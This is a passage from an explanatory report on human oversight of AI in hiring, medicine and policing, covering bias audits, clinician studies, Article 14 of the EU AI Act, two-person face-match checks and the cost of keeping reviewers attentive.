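| Ground truth needed | None for selection rates; correct answers for error rates; an agreed standard of fairness for both | The correct answer in that case |
| When the check happens | During development, then at intervals such as once a year | Usually before anyone acts on the output |
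| Who does it | Developers, statisticians and outside auditors | A specialist, a lay user following a procedure, or software |
| What it misses | Errors that affect all groups equally, and harm to one person | Patterns that appear only across many cases |

A hospital that relied on error checking alone could leave a disparity in place. Suppose a diagnostic tool is wrong for 4% of patients in one group and 8% in another, and reviewers catch half of the errors in each. The error rates fall to 2% and 4%. The gap has shrunk from four percentage points to two, but patients in the second group are still twice as likely to get a wrong diagnosis.

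Relying on bias methods alone could be worse, because a developer could equalize the two groups' error rates by raising the first group's to 8%. An audit that measured only the ratio between the rates would count this as a success, but 40 more patients in every 1,000 from the first group would get a wrong diagnosis, and nobody in the second group would be any safer.

Reviewers can also widen a disparity. If they caught half of the errors in the first group but only a quarter in the second, the remaining error rates would be 2% and 6%, and the second group's rate would rise from twice the first group's to three times. This could happen if staff know less about how a disease looks in the second group. A bias audit of the tool alone would miss the wider gap, which is another reason to monitor the final decisions. To bring both groups down to 2%, reviewers would have to catch three-quarters of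 the second group's errors, so a hospital has reason to spend more of its review time on that group.

Alarm systems can also have unequal error rates. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) warn that AI used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may miss more cases or raise more false alarms in patients unlike those in its training data. Doctors can recheck a patient the system has flagged, but when it raises no alarm, they have no output to review.

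A reviewer can also consider circumstances that no audit would measure. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the example of a teacher who learns that a struggling student has a learning disability or cares for siblings, and offers extra time or another form of assessment. An audit could show equal average marks for every ethnic group without revealing that this student needed help. Corrêa and colleagues also value having someone to hold responsible for an unfair result. But they acknowledge that overseers may trust the system too much, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it.

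### Treating unfairness as an error to detect

Langer and colleagues argue that managing bias and catching errors have more in common than the table suggests. They count both unfair and inaccurate outputs as errors, which people must reliably detect if human oversight is to reduce a system's risks. An overseer may therefore fail to recognise unfairness (low sensitivity), or see signs of it but be reluctant to report them (response bias).

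If a manager sees that a tool selects far fewer women but considers the evidence too weak to act on, they need a clearer threshold for raising the alarm. Managers who see one application at a time need information such as selection rates by group.

Measuring how often overseers catch unfair outputs requires a standard of fairness, and people disagree about which to use. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses an example from Langer and colleagues. The company that supplies a hiring tool promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. The tool then selects 30% of women and 40% of men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. This is unfair by the supplier's standard, but the employer's overseer might reasonably conclude that it is fair.

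At those rates, four of ten men and three of ten women would be selected. Selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, so the difference is very weak evidence of bias. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, but the overseer might still point out that more of the men met the job's requirements.

If the overseer approves the result, this is a missed error under the supplier's standard but might be a correct decision under a standard based on qualifications. The overseer's catch rate therefore depends on who sets the standard. Laux and Ruschemeier add that EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition, so a court might disagree with both the supplier and the employer. Some decisions, such as a court's own judgment, have no outside standard of correctness.

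Like bias, inaccuracy isn't always clear-cut. Doctors, for example, can reply differently to the same patient. But a biopsy can often resolve a disagreement about a diagnosis, while more data won't settle whether a fair employer should aim for equal selection rates or equal treatment of qualified applicants. Researchers can avoid this dispute in an experiment by building a system with a known bias, much as they plant errors in outputs.

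### Explanations of a biased diagnosis

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' breathing to fail.

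Each participant saw some cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray that marked the areas the model had relied on most. US regulators had hoped that such explanations would help clinicians notice a model's mistakes.

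Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far each kind of AI help changed that, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the heatmaps, clinicians regained only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy lost to the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left them less accurate than they were without AI.

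The heatmaps for the model that relied on age did contain a clue, because they highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs. To use the clue, a clinician had to understand what the colours meant and realise that the model was inferring the patient's age. An auditor could have found the same bias without a heatmap by comparing the model's predictions with the final diagnoses for patients above and below 80.

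Heatmaps may add little even when the model isn't deliberately biased. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The second increase was not statistically significant.

Telling people directly how biased a system is might work better. Daish and colleagues had 48 non-experts decide whether to grant parole to people from their balanced dataset. Each participant made decisions under three conditions: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a graphic of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. When participants saw the graphic, their decisions were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they worked alone.

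But adding the graphic made decisions only marginally fairer than the recommendations alone did. The researchers had also deliberately balanced the recommendations and generated the bias figures at random. The experiment shows that a reminder about bias can influence people, but it doesn't show that they can correct advice that is actually biased.

### What error checking could borrow

Bias auditors examine results whether or not anyone has complained about them. Random checks of approved AI outputs, such as re-reading scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed, would look for errors in the same way. But a simple random sample may contain too few people from a small group. In a sample of 500 approved outputs, a group that makes up 5% of patients would account for about 25. If 4% of that group's outputs were wrong, there would be a 36% chance that the sample contained none of the group's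 errors. Drawing a separate, larger sample from each small group avoids this.

Organisations could also report residual error rates by group. Of the AI discharge instructions evaluated in Seattle, 24% of those in Spanish and 97% of those in Somali contained a serious error. At those rates, a hospital that issued nine Spanish instructions for every Somali one would have an average serious-error rate of 31%, which would greatly understate the danger to Somali speakers.

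Researchers can measure the effects of AI advice and of the patient's demographic group in the same trial. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 physicians each watched a randomly assigned video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. They proposed a treatment plan before and after getting AI advice, without knowing that the researchers were also studying the influence of race and sex. This design can show whether the advice changes decisions, and whether it changes them more for one patient than for the other.

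Outside auditors could test reviewers as well as systems. A hospital that measures its own catch rate can plant easy errors, while an independent auditor has less reason to. But independent auditors also need data, which auditors in New York often struggled to get. To check how well reviewers catch errors, they would need the AI's original output, the reviewer's changes and the final result, including for cases in which nobody changed anything.

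Publishing the results would let patients and other hospitals compare them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format. They want old versions preserved because some employers in New York had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. They also want auditors to show how much missing data could change the results. A hospital's report on its reviewers would similarly need to include the number of errors they were tested on, since a 100% catch rate is much weaker evidence if there were only five.

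If publication were voluntary, hospitals would probably publish few reports, and most would be flattering. A hospital that published a catch rate of 40% could look more dangerous than a less safe hospital that had never measured its own. A publication rule would therefore have to apply to every hospital that uses such a tool, including those that say a doctor makes the final decision.

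## What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. It does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and the US rule on medical translations does not set one for translators either.

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An employer that buys a tool to rank job applicants is a deployer. The term excludes personal, non-professional use, so nobody has to appoint an overseer when someone at home asks a chatbot about a headache.

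### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains the main rules on human oversight. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph emphasises risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so oversight is a last layer of protection for a system that should already work well.

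Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider of a hiring tool might add a button for reopening rejected applications and tell employers to have someone read a sample of rejections every week.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

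- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 puts no duty on the overseers themselves. A recruiter who approves an AI tool's unfair rejection of a candidate hasn't broken it, but the tool's provider may have if the tool gave the recruiter no way to recognise the problem.

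Clause (b) requires only awareness, which may not help much. Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors, and Greek teachers who distrusted AI grading still corrected its harsh marks too little.

Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in those fields can lead to someone being detained.

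### What deployers must do

Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An employer would not meet this requirement if it had an intern approve an AI tool's rankings without the power to change them. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to do the job, though the article doesn't mention time.

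Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The logs could help an auditor work out a catch rate, but only if they show what the reviewer changed. Deployers must also tell people when a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk uses makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

### When the rules take effect

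As of early December 2026, deployers don't yet have to comply with any of these duties. The EU had planned to apply the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026, but postponed them in July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services
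- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU product legislation already regulates, a year later than planned

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards were late, as were the national authorities and procedures for assessing systems, and that these delays made compliance a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected.

The amendment also weakened a broader duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to help staff develop that understanding, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that they needn't guarantee any specific level. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the rule on competent overseers kept its wording, so an employer will still need a competent person to oversee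 a high-risk hiring tool.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14 doesn't define "effective". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed a definition while the Act was awaiting final approval. They take reducing risk as the main goal and argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can change the system or its effects. A recruiter whose objections everyone ignores doesn't have it.
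- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Sterz and colleagues add the fourth condition because a racist overseer of a university admissions system could meet the first three and use their power to reject applicants of colour.

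Article 14's clauses on overriding and stopping the system cover causal power, and its clauses on understanding the system cover epistemic access. The article barely addresses overseers' intentions. That could be a serious gap, because the recruiters and bankers whom the Commission's researchers interviewed generally put their employer's interests before fairness. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a manager who must both invite the best candidates to interview and guard against unfair selection.

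They also note that the list in paragraph 4 mentions a system's output but not its input. The user who didn't tell the chatbot that their headache was the worst they had ever had got advice that may have suited the milder headache they described. To catch the omission, an overseer would have had to question the user's description rather than the advice.

The definition is deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. A court therefore can't use it to determine whether a reviewer who catches 40% of errors is effective enough.

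In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into a plan an organisation could follow. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and divide it into three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report for one patient. In the systemic layer, a developer looks at results from many patients and retrains a system whose accuracy is falling. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. The heart-sound experiment shows why the systemic layer matters, since few participants remarked on the system's decline.

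Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for recording who monitors what, and who may intervene and when. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The Act's two-person check for biometric matches could fail in the same way.

### Why adding a person isn't enough

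Governments have used automated systems under human supervision that was mostly nominal. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes several cases, not all of which involve AI.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia, the Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external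 advisory group had no power to change the algorithm.

The Polish advisers needed time and permission to disagree, the Australian staff needed different targets, and Ofqual's advisers needed authority, so telling them to be more careful would have achieved little.

The EDPS also objects to using human oversight to excuse a poor system. IBM relied on doctors to catch the mistakes of Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. The EDPS argues that if a system violates fundamental rights, governments should ban it rather than appoint someone to oversee it.

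The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendations 95% of the time. The EDPS questions whether the officers were using their own judgement, but a high rate of agreement alone doesn't prove automation bias.

### Two people checking one face

In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid on suspicion of stealing purses in Louisiana, and he spent a week in jail before they realised they had the wrong man. Nautilus' *Human Super-Recognizers See Faces Better Than AI* (2023) reports that police had relied on facial recognition and blurry shop footage, and that the algorithm had missed a mole on Reid's face. A careful reviewer might have noticed the mole, but two reviewers could both have missed it because they would have been looking at the same blurry footage.

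How much a second reviewer helps depends on how well both reviewers can compare faces. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgements of how alike faces looked with those of six facial-recognition systems. Nearly 4,000 participants took a standard test of face recognition, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). Their ability varied widely, and those with the highest scores agreed most with the algorithms. Agreement sometimes differed between Black and white faces, and how it differed varied by system.

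Dobolyi says that an average person "may not be better than a specific model" and wants organisations to measure how good each reviewer is. Article 14 requires the two reviewers to be competent but doesn't require anyone to test them.

Suppose two average reviewers each confirm 35% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm the same false match about 12% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to about 24%. A single reviewer who confirms only 10% of false matches would do better than the pair in either case. Pairing that reviewer with an average one would do better still, as long as the stronger reviewer didn't relax because a colleague was also checking.

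Dobolyi and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the algorithms, not how many false matches they caught. If the most skilled people's judgments of faces resemble the algorithms', both may wrongly match the same lookalikes. Ahmed Abbasi, a co-author, says in an article from Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business that the best AI now equals the best human experts, but people and algorithms that are equally accurate may still make the same mistakes.

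The EDPS describes two versions of the "four-eyes principle". Either a second person reviews the first person's decision, or both decide without knowing what the other thinks. The Act's word "separately" suggests the second version, which makes it harder for one reviewer to sway the other.

Even when police are exempt from the two-person check, Article 26 bars them from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recordings after an event. They need some further basis for the decision, though not necessarily a second reviewer.

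### What it costs to keep a reviewer attentive

Checking each output takes effort, even for a skilled reviewer. University of Pennsylvania business operations researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that this effort becomes more expensive to secure as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their model in words. Lijo's calculation of how long to check a draft assumed that the reviewer weighs the full harm of a missed error, but in Bastani and Cachon's model the reviewer makes the effort while the employer bears most of the harm.

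A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. The employer can't see whether the reviewer reads an output carefully, but eventually learns whether an error got through, so it pays the reviewer only for each output that turns out to be right. Careful reading catches every error but takes effort that the reviewer values at 50 cents per output. Clicking "approve" without reading takes no effort and catches no errors.

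If 10% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who just clicks loses the payment one time in ten. With a payment of $5, the average loss is 50 cents per output, which equals the effort saved. With a smaller payment, the reviewer would be better off clicking. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer loses the payment one time in a hundred, so it has to be $50. In general,

payment ≥ cost of effort / error rate

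Suppose each missed error costs the employer $2,000.

| Outputs that are wrong | Payment needed per output | Average loss per output without review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $200 |
| 1% | $50 | $20 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $2 |

With the least accurate AI, the employer pays $5 for careful review to avoid a $200 loss. With a 1% error rate, it would have to pay $50 to avoid a $20 loss, so it skips careful review, even though the reading itself takes only 50 cents' worth of effort. Its costs are now $20 per output, four times what it paid with the worse AI. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and it could lead a sensible employer to prefer a less reliable system. Once the error rate falls to 0.1%, using the AI without review is the cheapest option.

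The example exaggerates the problem. Many reviewers care about their work, and some could lose a licence over a serious mistake. The employer could also pay a bonus for each error caught, which in this example would average 50 cents per output at any error rate. But the bonus would encourage reviewers to object to correct outputs, unless the employer can verify each objection.

The employer could also plant mistakes in another 9% of outputs and withhold payment when the reviewer missed one. Then 10% of outputs would again be wrong, and the payment could fall from $50 to about $5. Wharton suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

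The Act requires deployers to appoint overseers but not to give them an incentive to review outputs carefully. A deployer that finds careful review too expensive could appoint someone competent, pay them too little to make careful reading worthwhile, and still get routine approvals.

### Testing overseers before deployment

A regulator could use a checklist of questions to assess compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) suggests items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has learned about automation bias. A checklist takes few resources to apply, but an organisation could pass it even if its reviewers catch no errors.

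Alternatively, researchers could watch overseers at work for a set period and count how many errors they catch. They could also compare two screen designs or training courses this way. Article 14 doesn't require randomised trials of oversight, but an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, published when the Act was still a proposal, called for making them a compulsory part of the official assessment of high-risk systems. It argued that if overseers couldn't prevent a system's biases, nobody should use it in that form.

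Security screeners already work with planted errors. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fake threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. This keeps screeners alert and measures their performance. A hospital could similarly plant errors in AI-drafted messages, but it would need a reliable way to remove any that doctors missed before the messages reached patients.

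Making a test of reviewers more realistic can make it much longer. Suppose a hospital wants to test its reviewers on 100 planted errors, and each output takes two minutes to check. If half of the outputs contain an error, the test takes less than seven hours of reviewing. If only 2% do, which is closer to what reviewers might see at work, it takes about 167 hours. Even then, catching 60 of the 100 errors would be compatible with a true catch rate from about 50% to 69%.

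The hospital might also have to repeat the test whenever the software or the staff changed. A small employer may lack the money and expertise to run such a study. Providers could test a system once for all their customers, but results from the provider's volunteers may not apply to a customer's overworked staff. Where people disagree about what is fair, there may be no correct answers to score the overseer's decisions against.

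Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But ineffective oversight can clearly pass a checklist, so it might be better to choose which systems to test based on how much harm a missed error could do. The EDPS wants standard measures of oversight performance, which would at least let regulators compare results across organisations.

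### Keeping the duty when reviewers miss most errors

Suppose a test finds that reviewers catch only 30% of a system's errors. They would still correct 300 of every 1,000 wrong decisions, which would improve the results overall if they didn't also overturn many correct ones. If no one had the power to reverse a decision, even obvious mistakes would stand.

A named overseer also gives the public someone to hold to account, but that person can become a scapegoat. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator can end up taking the blame to protect the technology, as a car's crumple zone takes the impact to protect the driver. By Sterz and colleagues' reasoning, a reviewer without the time or information to find an error isn't morally responsible for missing it, but the manager who set the workload may be. Sterz and colleagues caution that their definition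 isn't a legal one.

The duty also makes it easier for people to contest a decision. The Act requires many deployers to tell people that AI is involved, and the law firm Steptoe advises deployers to also tell people about their right to an explanation. But an explanation is of little use unless somebody can change the outcome, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to reverse an output. An appeal can also give the reviewer new facts, such as the reason for a gap in an applicant's career. The EDPS recommends clear appeal procedures and wants organisations to use complaints to find patterns of error.

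Appeals can't replace review, because people only appeal if they suspect a mistake that hurt them. A Greek student who got 5 for work that deserved 8 might appeal if they suspected the mark was wrong, but a student who got 5 for work that deserved 2 has no reason to.
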